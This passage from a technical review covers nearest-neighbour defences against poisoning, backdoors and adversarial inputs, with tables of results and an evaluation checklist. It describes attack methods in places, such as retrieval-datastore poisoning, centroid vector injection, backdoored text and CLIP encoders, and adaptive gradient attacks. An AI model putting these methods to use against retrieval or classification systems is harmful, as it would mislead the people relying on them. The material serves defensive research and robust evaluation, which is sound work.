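| k = 22 | 0 | 0.3 |

The filter again needed a k of about twice the number of poisons. It usually failed when the poisons outnumbered the real examples of the target's class, because no choice of k could then give the real examples a majority around each poison. It was also weaker when the target belonged to none of the classes. When the attacker wanted flower photographs classified as ships, the attack still succeeded 66 per cent of the time with k set to 50. Stopping it required a k of more than 150, which removed over 70 images, 45 of them clean.

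These attackers did not know about the filter. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* used the same attack with 500 poisons, and the attack still succeeded 75 per cent of the time after filtering. By the rule of thumb, k would have to exceed 1,000 for clean neighbours to outvote that many poisons around one target. Two filters that look for unusual groups of embeddings within a class stopped the attack completely, probably because 500 poisons in one place form an obvious group.

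Other poisons are embedded among images that share their label. *Witches' Brew* (2020), which attacks networks trained from scratch, alters images so that the weight updates they cause during training also push the network towards mislabelling the target. On CIFAR-10, with 1 per cent of the training data poisoned, the attack succeeded 90 per cent of the time. The poisons' embeddings were distributed like those of clean images with the same label. In one test, an outlier filter that removed 500 images caught 248 poisons, while removing 500 at random would have caught 200. A neighbour vote should do little better, since it passes a poison surrounded by images with the same label.

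A backdoor attack trains the network to associate a trigger, such as a small patch, with one class. The attacker can later add the trigger to any image to make the network predict that class. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* put a patch on 5 per cent of CIFAR-10's training images, all from the attacker's target class. With a patch of random-looking squares, the attack succeeded 69.9 per cent of the time without a defence and 73.3 per cent with Deep k-NN, a difference within the margin of error. The patched images had correct labels and plenty of neighbours from their own class, so the filter had no basis for removing them.

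*SAGE* (2026) still uses Deep k-NN as its most directly comparable baseline for attacks without triggers. Poisons in language-model data, like those in *Witches' Brew*, can resemble ordinary examples. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisons into 5,040 ordinary mathematics examples and tried three anomaly detectors and a language-model judge. Most configurations found none of the poisons. None of these methods was a neighbour vote, but fluent, relevant poisons would also be difficult to detect with a vote.

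### Backdoors in the encoder's training data

CLIP-style encoders learn from images paired with captions, usually collected from the web without review. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) note that poisoning 0.01 per cent of the pairs can be enough to create a backdoor, which is about 230 pairs in a collection of 2.3 million. An attacker can sometimes replace web images by buying the expired domains that hosted them.

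Deep k-NN's rule relies on class labels, so it doesn't apply to images paired with captions. Huang and colleagues look for isolated images instead. They train an encoder on the suspect data, embed the images and compare them in random batches of 1,024. Images with the same trigger cluster together, away from clean images. But at a poisoning rate of 0.01 per cent, a poisoned image has a 90 per cent chance of being the only one in its batch, in which case its nearest neighbours are clean images some distance away.

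The distance to the k-th neighbour already detects many poisons. A refinement, the simplified local outlier factor (SLOF), compares that distance with the same measurement for each neighbour:

SLOF(q) = average over the k neighbours o of [k-dist(q) / k-dist(o)],

where k-dist is the distance to the k-th neighbour. If the k-th neighbour is 0.9 away and the neighbours' own k-th neighbours are all 0.3 away, the score is 3. A clean image in a sparse region might also have a distance of 0.9, but if its neighbours do too, its score is only 1. A further version, dimensionality-aware outlier detection (DAO), raises each ratio to the power of the neighbour's local intrinsic dimensionality. In the first case, a dimensionality of 2 would raise the score from 3 to 9.

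The table gives the AUROC in per cent for two encoder designs, ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/16.

| Attack | ResNet-50, distance | ResNet-50, DAO | ViT, distance | ViT, DAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, caption replaced | 99.8 | 99.9 | 98.5 | 95.3 |
| Patch, caption unchanged | 96.8 | 97.1 | 69.2 | 70.8 |
| Image blended with a cartoon | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 84.5 |
| Three triggers, several targets | 98.5 | 98.8 | 78.3 | 86.8 |

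Detection was much less reliable with ViT, and the more elaborate score sometimes performed worse than plain distance. Huang and colleagues suggest filtering the data with a ResNet-50 and then training whichever encoder the defender wants.

They removed the 10 per cent of pairs with the highest DAO scores and trained a new ResNet-50 encoder on the rest. Most attacks then succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time, and accuracy on ordinary images barely changed. At a poisoning rate of 0.01 per cent, however, at least 999 of every 1,000 removed pairs were clean. Removing them may have done little harm because web data contain many useless pairs, such as captions attached to a "no longer available" notice. Removing the same share of a carefully chosen dataset might reduce accuracy more.

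Scoring the data took 15 minutes on four GPUs, but training each encoder took about 100 GPU-hours. A defender who starts with untrusted data must train once to find the poisons and again without them. *TraceGuard* (2026) avoids the first training run by searching with frozen CLIP encoders, using ten neighbours per example. This is useful only if those encoders are clean.

A public encoder can contain a backdoor that nobody planted. Huang and colleagues found 798 near-identical pictures of a birthday cake in a widely used dataset, all with the same caption. They reconstructed a trigger for this caption from a public OpenCLIP encoder. Adding the trigger to ImageNet pictures produced the unwanted answer 98.9 per cent of the time.

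### Poisoning the datastore

A bad entry in a datastore takes effect without any training. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) covers attacks on systems that look up text before a language model answers. PoisonedRAG, for example, inserts passages that rank highly for a question and steer the model towards a chosen answer. *Query Obfuscation with Embedding-Optimized Noise (EON)* (2026) points out a related weakness in semantic caches, which reuse a stored answer when a new question has a similar embedding, so one crafted entry can affect other users.

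An attacker can make a few well-placed vectors appear in the results of a large share of searches. Suppose the entries in a cluster all lie 1 unit from its centre, in unrelated directions. In a space with many dimensions, they are about √2 (1.41) units from one another. A false entry at the centre is closer to every member than the members are to each other, so it becomes a neighbour of them all.

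*Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026) describes an attack that divides a text database into more than 3,000 clusters and inserts false vectors at their centres. The false vectors made up 1 per cent of the database, but in one test they took between 75 and 81 per cent of the places in the top ten results, depending on the search index. Approximate search gave no useful protection. The attacker in this test could read the whole database and insert vectors directly. An attacker who can submit only images or text must also find an input whose embedding is close to the intended vector.

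An attacker can also change the labels of existing entries. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) studies a system that classifies network traffic by looking up labelled examples. Discarding every retrieved entry below a fixed similarity threshold removed too many useful neighbours, and more were kept by ranking entries lower when their labels did not fit their embeddings. Lowering an entry's rank is safer than deleting it when the check may be wrong, but a determined attacker may still get past the check.

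### The vote-margin certificate

A nearest-neighbour vote can guarantee that poisoned examples won't change a prediction, which filters can't do. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020) proved in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* that if the winning label leads by enough votes, a stated number of poisoned examples can't change the prediction, whatever the attacker does to them.

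Removing, adding or modifying one stored example changes at most one of the k voters. Removing an example can let the next closest one into the vote, adding an example can push one neighbour out, and modifying an example can replace one neighbour with another. At worst, the leading label loses a vote and the runner-up gains it, so the lead falls by 2.

Suppose k is 50, and the vote is 38 for "dog", 7 for "cat" and 5 for other labels. The lead is 31. Fifteen changes can reduce it by at most 30, so "dog" still wins by at least one vote. Sixteen changes could reduce it by 32, which would put "cat" ahead. If s_a and s_b are the votes for the leader and the runner-up, the prediction cannot change as long as the number of changed examples is at most

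⌈(s_a − s_b + τ) / 2⌉ − 1,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up, and τ is 1 if the leader would win a tie and 0 otherwise. For a lead of 31, both values of τ give 15.

The proof holds only if the system uses fixed rules to break ties, both between labels and between examples at the same distance. If it broke ties at random, the neighbours could change for reasons unrelated to the poison. Jia and colleagues suggest ranking the examples by a cryptographic hash, a fixed code computed from each example's contents.

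In practice, a defender usually sees the datastore only after any poisoning has happened, but the certificate still helps. If the current datastore gives a lead of 31, then every datastore that differs from it by up to 15 examples gives the same label. If at most 15 examples were poisoned, the clean original is one of these datastores, so the poisoning did not change the label, though the label may have been wrong from the start.

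Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the system classifies correctly and certifies against attacks of a given size. It is a lower limit on accuracy under any such attack. With k = 50, even a unanimous vote is certified against at most 25 changes, while poisoning 1 per cent of CIFAR-10's training images means changing 500. Jia and colleagues therefore used k = 5,000, the number of training images per class in CIFAR-10. A larger k lowers accuracy when there is no attack but makes certified accuracy fall more slowly as the number of poisons grows.

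The main competing defences at the time also used votes, but they trained classifiers to cast them, while the nearest-neighbour defence trained none. Bagging trains each classifier on a random sample of the data, so one poisoned example can end up in many samples. Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA) splits the data into separate parts and trains one classifier on each. Modifying an example can move it from one part to another and so corrupt two classifiers. In the comparison, bagging used 1,000 classifiers, and DPA used 2,500 on MNIST and 500 on CIFAR-10.

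Neighbour voting had higher certified accuracy than bagging and DPA on MNIST and CIFAR-10 when all three methods were tuned to similar accuracy without an attack. The best version lets every example within a fixed radius vote, instead of a fixed number of neighbours. With 1,000 poisoned examples on MNIST, Jia and colleagues report that this version's certified accuracy was 22.9 per cent higher than bagging's and 40.8 per cent higher than DPA's.

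Part of that advantage comes from certifying several test inputs together. Suppose the system predicts "3" for one input and "8" for another, each with a lead of 5, and the attacker can change three examples. Three changes can overturn either prediction alone, so both would count as lost if certified separately. To overturn both, the attacker could add three examples that count against both leaders, but would also have to remove two voters for "3" and two for "8", which is one more removal than the attacker has. At least one prediction survives, so certified accuracy for the pair is one half instead of zero. On MNIST with 1,000 poisons, this joint method raised certified accuracy by 15.1 per cent.

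The argument fails for a fixed number of neighbours, because each added example also pushes an existing voter out.

### The assumption of a clean encoder

The certificate assumes that changing one example leaves all the other embeddings unchanged. This is true if the encoder is frozen and was not trained on the examples in question. If the defender fine-tunes the encoder on the datastore, as in KNN-BERT, one poisoned example can affect the weights and move every embedding. The number of changed votes then has no simple limit, so the certificate no longer applies.

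The defence can also fail if the pre-trained encoder already contains a backdoor. Suppose the trigger moves any image's embedding into the middle of the "frog" class. All 50 neighbours may then be correctly labelled frogs, so a wrong prediction would receive a valid certificate that it can withstand at least 24 changes to the datastore. Cleaning the datastore doesn't help, because none of its examples are poisoned.

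An attacker can poison a trained encoder, so Jia and colleagues ran their main tests without one. They described each image by the directions of its edges, using a fixed formula that an attacker can't poison. They also tried CLIP embeddings on CIFAR-10 and report that certified accuracy with 500 poisoned examples rose by 43.0 per cent. This test assumed that CLIP was clean, so a defender who wants the same gain has to trust the encoder's supplier.

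Testing a pre-trained encoder's accuracy won't show whether it can be trusted. *DisarmRAG* (2025) altered text encoders so that chosen questions would retrieve the attacker's passages. On one standard benchmark, the main retrieval score dropped by only 0.23 per cent with one targeted question and 1.36 per cent with 25. A defender comparing scores before deployment could easily miss such a change.

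### Certifying a classifier with few examples

With only ten examples per class, a certificate based on votes can cover just a few changes. Lai, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models*, designed LeFCert for this case. It uses CLIP's embeddings of pictures and class names, and replaces the vote with a score for each class c:

R_c = (sum of the kept p_i) + λ · (average of the kept q_i) · d(x, t_c)

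Here p_i is the distance from the new image x to the class's i-th example, q_i is the distance from that example to the class name t_c, and d(x, t_c) is the distance from the new image to the class name. All distances are between embeddings. LeFCert sorts the p and q values separately, discards the M largest and M smallest of each, and predicts the class with the lowest score. The weight λ sets how much the class names influence the score.

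Trimming limits how far an attacker can move the score. Suppose λ = 0, M = 1 and the five examples are at distances 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9. Trimming removes 0.1 and 0.9, and the remaining distances give a score of 1.2. An attacker who can change one example raises the score most by moving the closest example far away, which leaves 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9 after trimming and gives a score of 1.8. The attacker lowers it most by moving the furthest example very close, which leaves 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4 and gives a score of 0.8. The score therefore stays between 0.8 and 1.8 if the attacker changes only one example.

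To certify a prediction against T changes, LeFCert checks every way of dividing them between the predicted class and a rival. The prediction is safe if, for every rival and every division, the predicted class's highest possible score is below the rival's lowest.

The table gives certified accuracy in per cent for five classes with ten examples each. FCert is an earlier method that uses the same trimming but not the class names.

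| Images | Changed examples | kNN vote | DPA | FCert | LeFCert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-FS, small images | 0 | 80 | 88 | 88 | 98 |
| CIFAR-FS, small images | 3 | 48 | 60 | 72 | 96 |
| Tiered-ImageNet, photographs | 0 | 82 | 88 | 92 | 98 |
| Tiered-ImageNet, photographs | 3 | 56 | 66 | 70 | 92 |
| CUB-200, birds | 0 | 86 | 94 | 96 | 96 |
| CUB-200, birds | 3 | 46 | 66 | 66 | 84 |

Each figure comes from 50 test images, so a two-point gap is a single image, but LeFCert's lead with three changes is much larger. LeFCert was nearly as fast as the kNN vote, taking 2.13 seconds for the CIFAR-FS test against 2.04. With five changes, the attacker controls half of a class's examples, and all four methods certify nothing. In a larger test on CIFAR-FS with four changes, LeFCert certified 90 per cent and FCert 37. Taking into account that the attacker must use the same four changes against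 every test image raised LeFCert's figure to 94.

A variant called LeFCert-LD can certify some predictions beyond that limit by assuming the attacker makes only small changes to each poisoned picture. It certified 48 per cent on Tiered-ImageNet with seven poisons, but the test took about an hour instead of 5.5 seconds.

Most of LeFCert's advantage over FCert comes from the class names, which the attacker can't change. Poisoned examples couldn't affect a classifier that used only the names. Lai and colleagues consider such classifiers too inaccurate, but their comparison of certified accuracy doesn't include one. A defender should first measure how accurate a names-only classifier is, since one that is accurate enough doesn't need examples.

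Neither option protects against a poisoned CLIP encoder. A backdoor could move an image's embedding close to both the examples and the name of the wrong class, so every term in the score would favour the attacker's answer.

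## Testing the defence with attacks that know about it

A vote-margin certificate covers changes to the datastore but not to the input. Researchers usually test a defence against altered inputs by attacking it and counting the wrong answers. The result depends on the attack as much as on the defence. Several nearest-neighbour defences looked strong in their first tests but lost much of their apparent protection against attacks designed for them.

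### Why votes mislead attacks

Most attacks on image classifiers follow a gradient, which measures how changing each pixel would affect the classifier's error. A nearest-neighbour vote rarely provides a useful gradient. Suppose an input's five nearest neighbours vote three to two for "dog", and the sixth-nearest example is a cat. Moving the input slightly closer to that cat doesn't change the vote until the cat replaces one of the dogs among the five nearest, when the vote jumps to three to two for "cat". The gradient is zero on either side of the jump and doesn't exist at the jump itself. An attack that follows the gradient therefore never changes the original picture, and the tester concludes that the defence has held.

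This problem is called gradient masking. A small change that fools the system may well exist, but the gradient doesn't help an attacker find it.

When Papernot and McDaniel tested Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, they avoided zero gradients by attacking the network's output or its first-layer embedding instead of the nearest-neighbour vote.

### A smooth stand-in for the vote

Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, attacked the vote more directly. Their attack picks a set of guide images from a wrong class and tries to bring them all into the input's neighbourhood. In the real vote, a stored example counts fully if it lies within a certain distance η of the input, the distance to the k-th neighbour, and not at all if it lies further away. The attack replaces this switch with a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve:

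σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−4u))

It then looks for the change δ to the image x that minimises

sum over guide images g and layers l of w_g · σ(‖f_l(g) − f_l(x + δ)‖ − η_l), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where f_l computes the embedding at layer l. The weight w_g is 1 for guide images of the wrong class and −1 for any of the true class.

A guide image that lies 0.5 beyond the threshold adds 0.88 to the sum. If the attack brings it to within 0.4 of the threshold, it adds 0.83, so the sum reflects this progress even though the real vote hasn't changed. An image 3 units beyond the threshold adds almost exactly 1, and moving it slightly closer barely changes the sum. The attack therefore concentrates on images close to joining the vote.

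The test used MNIST, with Papernot and McDaniel's network design and 75 neighbours at each of four layers. The attacker knew the training images, the network's weights, k, the distance and the calibration set. The "earlier attack" in the table is Papernot and McDaniel's. The averages for change and credibility include only the attacked images that received a wrong label.

| Attack | Limit on the change | Accuracy | Average l2 change | Average credibility |
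|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98.83% | – | 0.66 |
| Earlier attack | l-infinity, 0.2 | 88.91% | 2.66 | 0.08 |
| Smooth stand-in | l-infinity, 0.2 | 17.44% | 3.48 | 0.10 |
| Earlier attack | l2, about 3.5 | 50.04% | 3.44 | 0.14 |
| Smooth stand-in | l2, about 3.5 | 0.59% | 3.38 | 0.38 |

With the same l-infinity limit, the earlier attack lowered the defence's accuracy by about 10 points and the new one lowered it by 81. When Sitawarin and Wagner raised the limit to 0.3, accuracy fell to zero.

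In one example, the attack made the system read a picture of a six as a five. At the first layer most of the picture's neighbours were still sixes, and at the last layer almost all were fives. Papernot and McDaniel had predicted this kind of disagreement between layers, but the wrong label still had the most neighbours in total.

Sitawarin and Wagner also tried an attack that needs no gradients and blends the picture with the average image of another class until the label changes. Accuracy fell to 13.1 per cent, but the average l2 change was 4.4, which people could easily see. Such a crude attack is a quick check on a more elaborate attack, which ought to succeed with smaller changes, but it doesn't show that a defence is weak.

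An attacker can also approximate the neighbour vote with a trained network. Li, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *AdvKNN*, trained a single-layer network to predict how an input's neighbours would divide among the classes. This network is smooth, so ordinary attacks such as BIM can follow its gradient. On MNIST, the accuracy of Deep k-Nearest Neighbors fell to 16.8 per cent when BIM targeted the original network and to 6.0 per cent when it targeted the approximation. On house numbers, the figures were 17.9 and 10.2 per cent.

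The stand-in didn't always strengthen the attack. When Li and colleagues attacked a vote at a single layer on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures, BIM cut accuracy to 5.8 per cent without the stand-in but only to 7.5 per cent with it, so a tester needs to try both.

### How small a change is enough

In 2020 the same two researchers improved their attack and used it to re-examine three defences. Sitawarin and Wagner (2020), in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, look for the smallest l2 change that produces a wrong label. For a plain vote on pixels, the attack minimises

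sum over guide images g of max{w_g · (‖g − (x + δ)‖² − η²) + Δ, 0} + c · ‖δ‖²,

where Δ is a tiny positive number that prevents ties and c sets how heavily the attack penalises large changes. For the other defences, it measures the distances between embeddings instead.

If η² is 4, a wrong-class guide image at a squared distance of 5 adds about 1 to the sum, and one at 3.9 adds nothing because it already has a vote. Once enough of these images have votes, the remaining optimisation can make the change smaller.

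The 2020 attack also recomputes its guide images and threshold every 20 steps or so. The 2019 attack chose them once, at the start, and they became less suitable as the altered image moved away from the original. Half of the guide images now come from the true class, and the attack pushes the altered image away from these. It also runs several times from different starting points, including nearby images of other classes, because a search that starts only from the original image can get stuck.

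These improvements brought the attack much closer to the smallest change that causes an error, in a case where that change can be computed exactly. For a single nearest neighbour on raw pixels, a method by Yang and colleagues divides the space into regions, one around each stored image, and finds the closest point in a region with the wrong label. With 2,000 stored images of threes and fives, this took about 30 hours, and the smallest changes averaged 2.48. The 2020 attack took five minutes and found changes averaging 2.75, which is 11 per cent too large. The 2019 attack's changes averaged 3.43, or 39 per cent too large.

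The exact method isn't practical for larger votes, because each possible set of k neighbours can have its own region. With k = 5 and 2,000 images, there could be up to 265 trillion regions. The method also can't handle a vote on embeddings, because the network bends the flat boundaries between regions. Testers therefore have only attacks like these for the defences that matter in practice, with no exact answer to check them against.

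The next table gives the average l2 change needed to fool each system, so higher numbers are better for the defender. All the systems used the same small network design on MNIST. Sitawarin and Wagner used the Carlini-Wagner attack on the two networks without a lookup, and both versions of their own method on each lookup defence.

| System | Ordinary encoder, 2019 attack | Ordinary encoder, 2020 attack | Adversarially trained encoder, 2019 attack | Adversarially trained encoder, 2020 attack |
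|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | – | 1.40 | – | 2.83 |
| Deep k-Nearest Neighbors | 1.99 | 1.75 | 2.68 | 2.46 |
| Vote at a single layer | 2.10 | 1.52 | 2.93 | 2.30 |
| Dubey and colleagues' method | 2.01 | 1.26 | 2.70 | 2.40 |

The entries for the network alone come from the Carlini-Wagner attack and appear under the 2020 columns only for comparison.

Under the 2019 attack, all three defences appeared much more robust than the undefended network, and the single-layer vote on an adversarially trained encoder appeared more robust than the adversarially trained network alone. The 2020 attack fooled all three with smaller changes to the input than it needed for the adversarially trained network alone, and it needed a smaller change for the method of Dubey and colleagues than for the undefended network.

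Fooling Deep k-Nearest Neighbors still required a 25 per cent larger change to the image than fooling the ordinary network. A team that can't retrain its encoder might value that advantage. But the comparison used only 100 images per system, and a better attack could reduce the advantage further.

In Sitawarin and Wagner's results, adding a lookup to the adversarially trained encoder made it easier to fool but more accurate on ordinary digits. The single-layer vote scored 98.7 per cent on those digits, compared with 96.5 per cent for the network alone.

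Sitawarin and Wagner had proposed the single-layer vote themselves in *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (2019), where they reported that it beat the best existing defences. On CIFAR-10, with an adversarially trained encoder, the average change needed to fool the classifier was 2.30, compared with 1.24 for the same encoder without the vote. They had tested it with a simplified form of their first attack, which left out the smooth threshold. After the stronger attack found smaller changes, they said the results they had reported were inaccurate.

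Sitawarin and Wagner's original paper contained two warnings. When they used an encoder trained to resist l-infinity attacks, their gradient attack hardly ever succeeded, which made the system look extremely robust. They then tried a boundary attack, which uses only the predicted label and searches along the border between two classes. On the first hundred test images, it fooled the system with changes averaging only about 2.0, so they concluded that the gradient attack had probably failed because of gradient masking. The second warning came from an ordinary encoder on CIFAR-10, where adding the vote lowered the average change needed to fool the system from 0.21 to 0.14.

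The 2020 results don't show how well the web-scale image search would do against the same kind of attack. Sitawarin and Wagner rebuilt the method of Dubey and colleagues for MNIST, with the training set as the datastore and equal weights for all 50 neighbours. They didn't attack the ImageNet system, which searches a billion photographs and weights neighbours by confidence, and they say their results don't prove it would fail. They also say their attack has clear advantages over the ones Dubey and colleagues used, so the original ImageNet figures don't show how well the system would resist it.

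### Credibility under attack

Deep k-Nearest Neighbors can reject an input as well as label it, so an attacker may need both a wrong label and a high credibility score. In the 2019 test, most attacked digits scored below 0.1, while about 55 per cent of ordinary ones scored above 0.9, so a cut-off might seem to separate them easily.

Sitawarin and Wagner tried a credibility cut-off of 0.1. Accuracy on ordinary digits fell from 98.83 to 91.15 per cent, which is consistent with the conformal guarantee that allows this cut-off to reject about 10 per cent of ordinary inputs. The cut-off still let through 28 per cent of the attacked images at an l-infinity limit of 0.2, and 43 per cent at 0.3. The attack didn't try to raise credibility, so these figures probably overstate the defence's robustness.

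Li and colleagues produced attacks that were harder to filter, with an average credibility of 0.46 and an average l2 change of 3.0. In one of their tests, a cut-off of 0.5 caught 71 per cent of the attacked digits but also rejected 48 per cent of ordinary ones.

The best evidence for credibility comes from the 2020 attack, which Sitawarin and Wagner changed to accept a result only if nearly all the neighbours had the wrong label. Requiring about 98 per cent of the neighbours to agree, which gives a credibility of at least 0.275, raised the average l2 change from 1.75 to 3.39. Requiring all of them to agree raised it to 4.03. For comparison, shifting every pixel of an MNIST image by 0.14 gives an l2 change of about 4.

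Changes of that size are easy to see and often add features of the wrong class. Sitawarin and Wagner therefore think credibility could be a good filter for l2 attacks on MNIST, but they warn that a better attack might prove them wrong.

However, with a cut-off of 0.275, the filter could reject up to about 28 per cent of ordinary digits under the conformal guarantee. MNIST is a favourable case, because the neighbours of its ordinary images mostly agree. On house numbers and traffic signs, a larger share of ordinary images have low credibility, so the same protection would mean rejecting more of them.

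### Colour photographs and partial knowledge

MNIST is a poor guide to harder images, and the next improvement came from attacks on CIFAR-10. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *ASK*, replace the vote with a loss that compares the input's similarity to each class. For each class c, the attack finds the K stored examples closest to the original image and computes

S_c = e^(average similarity to those K examples / τ),

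where τ is a temperature. For an image whose true class is y, the loss is

−log [S_y / (sum of S_c over all classes)].

The attack changes the image to make this loss as large as possible. Suppose there are two classes, τ is 0.1, and the image has a similarity of 0.90 to its own class and 0.80 to the other. The fraction in brackets is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If a small change brings the similarities to 0.88 and 0.83, the fraction drops to 0.62 and the loss rises to 0.47. The loss can rise even if all the neighbours stay the same, so its gradient still gives the attack a direction in which to change the image.

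Wang and colleagues tested the attack on Deep k-Nearest Neighbors with an adversarially trained encoder and five neighbours. The attack could change each pixel by at most 8 levels out of 255. The table shows the model's accuracy under three attacks, with the neighbours' vote taken in different parts of the network.

| Attack | Vote at block 3 | Vote at block 4 | Vote at both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sitawarin and Wagner, 2019 | 60.7% | 50.8% | 54.9% |
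| AdvKNN | 58.9% | 50.5% | 54.1% |
| ASK | 35.1% | 36.7% | 41.0% |

Either of the two older attacks would have led a tester to overestimate the defence's robustness by at least 13 points. Their results were almost the same, which the tester might have taken as confirmation. The comparison left out the improved 2020 attack, which might have produced a result closer to ASK's.

Hiding the defence's settings gave limited protection. When the defence took its vote at block 4 and the attack targeted only block 3, accuracy was 55.2 per cent. But an attacker who doesn't know the block can target both, which lowered accuracy to 37.1 per cent, almost as far as targeting block 4 alone. The attack also worked well when the attacker guessed too large a value of k.

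These results are more favourable to the lookup than the MNIST ones. Under a PGD attack of the same size, the adversarially trained network's own output was 31.7 per cent accurate, less than the vote under ASK at either block. On ten ImageNet classes, the network's accuracy under attack was 19.6 per cent and the vote's was between 26.7 and 34.5 per cent. So a vote may make an adversarially trained encoder more robust on photographs. The evidence is tentative because each system faced a different attack, and a stronger attack on the vote could remove the difference.

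The neighbours of the original image also helped to predict which attacks would fail. Among images that resisted ASK, 87 per cent had 50 neighbours with the same label, compared with 23 per cent of those that didn't. An image in the middle of its class is harder to move out of that class. But a defender can't use this directly as a filter, because the system receives only the altered image.

Wang and colleagues also used the loss for defence, by training the network on examples that maximise it. This training raised accuracy under ASK from 41.0 to 45.9 per cent with the vote at both blocks, but it changes the encoder's weights.

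### Defect detection with frozen DINOv2 embeddings

The few-shot defect detector built on DINOv2, a modern encoder, raises the same problem. It scores a picture by measuring the distance from each small patch to the nearest stored patch, then averaging the largest 1 per cent of those distances.

In *Towards Adversarial Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification in DINOv2-based Few-Shot Anomaly Detection*, Khan and Krawczyk (2025) attacked the detector by first training a linear classifier to recognise defective patches. They used the classifier's gradient for one FGSM step, changing pixels by at most 8 levels, and then ran the altered picture through the detector. With four reference images per product, the detector's AUROC on MVTec-AD, a standard collection of industrial pictures, fell from 97.6 to 59.7 per cent.

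A later revision, *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models*, instead trained a small network to predict the distance to the nearest stored patch. The network's ranking of patches had a correlation above 0.85 with the real ranking for every product. This network guided the 20-step PGD attack that lowered the AUROC to 25.8 per cent at the same pixel limit. The detector was already this vulnerable when it was first tested, but the first attack was too weak to show it.

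An attacker may not need a stand-in, because a distance, unlike a vote, changes smoothly as the input moves. The attacker can hold the current nearest patch fixed, calculate the gradient of the distance to it, take a step and search again. Comparing this direct attack with the one that uses the small network would be a useful check.

Khan and Krawczyk then added a defence that leaves DINOv2 frozen. It makes eight copies of the picture, most of them shifted by a few random pixels, and takes the median distance for each patch. A small purifying network also corrects the embeddings before the search. It learns from the reference images to turn the embeddings of noisy or attacked versions back into those of the originals, and to leave clean embeddings unchanged.

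At each step, the adaptive attack calculates the gradient through the purifying network and averages it over ten random shifts. The table gives the AUROC, in per cent, for spotting pictures of defective products, with four reference images per product.

| Collection | Undefended, attacked | Defended, no attack | Defended, standard PGD | Defended, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec-AD | 25.8 | 97.7 | 76.2 | 67.1 |
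| VisA | 24.9 | 89.5 | 61.8 | 62.5 |
| MPDD | 32.1 | 76.3 | 59.4 | 55.4 |

The defence still helps a great deal against an attacker who knows about it. Khan and Krawczyk put the extra loss under the adaptive attack at 5 to 10 points, but on VisA that attack did slightly less damage than the standard one. It was also weaker in two of the three tests of how well the detector located defects. The adaptive attack therefore probably isn't as strong as it could be, and the detector's true scores under attack may be lower.

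The choice of attack also affects the comparison with retrained systems. PatchGuard, a detector that trains its own network on the full training set, scored 68.3 per cent on MVTec-AD under standard PGD. The frozen detector scored 76.2 per cent under the same attack, about eight points higher, but its 67.1 per cent under the adaptive attack is about a point below PatchGuard's standard PGD score. On VisA and MPDD, PatchGuard was at least 11 points ahead under the standard attack.

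A larger encoder didn't make the detector more robust to attack. Under standard PGD on MVTec-AD, the defended system scored 76.2 per cent with the smallest DINOv2 model tested and 69.8 per cent with the largest.

### When randomness hides the weakness

The random shifts in that defence also make it harder to test, because the gradient for one shift may not suit the next. Suppose brightening a certain pixel helps the attack overall, but a single random draw gives the correct direction only 60 per cent of the time. An attack that uses one draw per step moves the pixel the wrong way in 40 per cent of its steps. If it takes the majority over 100 draws, it is right about 97 per cent of the time. Averaging gradients over random draws in this way is called expectation over transformation (EOT).

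*Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) used a frozen diffusion model, an image generator that learns by removing noise from pictures. The method adds noise to the input, takes an embedding from inside the generator and passes it to a small trained classifier. It uses this classifier instead of nearest neighbours, but it also relies on a frozen encoder to resist attack. The paper reported greater robustness than several other methods, including some with robust pre-training.

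In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) retested one version of the defence, which had a reported accuracy of 46.0 per cent under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. A simple attack that averaged over the random noise reduced this to 17.3 per cent. Most of the reported protection had come from the noise disrupting AutoAttack.

Frozen diffusion embeddings seem to have some robustness of their own. When Huang and colleagues fixed the noise so that the system always gave the same answer to the same input, a linear classifier on the embeddings resisted small changes better than an ordinary network did, but much less well than an adversarially trained one. RobustBench, a public ranking of image defences, excludes systems that make random choices while answering, because adaptive attacks often break them and testing them properly takes a lot of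 computation.

The same caution applies to nearest-neighbour defences with less obvious randomness, such as a search that samples part of the datastore for each query.

### A checklist for a sound evaluation

A team can use the following checks on its own defence, or to judge someone else's results:

1. Fix the norm, the size limit and the attacker's knowledge in advance. In the main test, give the attacker the encoder, the datastore, k, the layers, the distance and any thresholds. Tests that hide some of these can come afterwards.
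2. Attack the whole decision. If the system rejects inputs with low credibility or distant neighbours, the attack should aim for a wrong label that also passes those checks.
3. Use a smooth stand-in to choose the changes, but judge success on the real system with its real search. Recompute the neighbours as the image moves, and start from several points, including images of other classes.
4. Try more than one stand-in, an ordinary attack on the network, and an attack that copies the embedding of a picture from the desired class. For each input, count the defence as beaten if any attack succeeds.
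5. Run a label-only attack on a hundred or so inputs. If it finds smaller changes than the gradient attack does, the gradient attack is not working properly.
6. Raise the size limit until accuracy reaches zero. With no limit, an attacker can simply substitute a picture of another class, so an attack that levels off above zero is faulty.
7. Average the gradient over any random choices, and repeat the test with the randomness switched off. Keep adding steps and draws until accuracy stops falling.
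8. Attack the same encoder without the lookup, using its own output or a small trained classifier, and attack an adversarially trained network of the same design. Put as much effort into these attacks as into the one on the defence.
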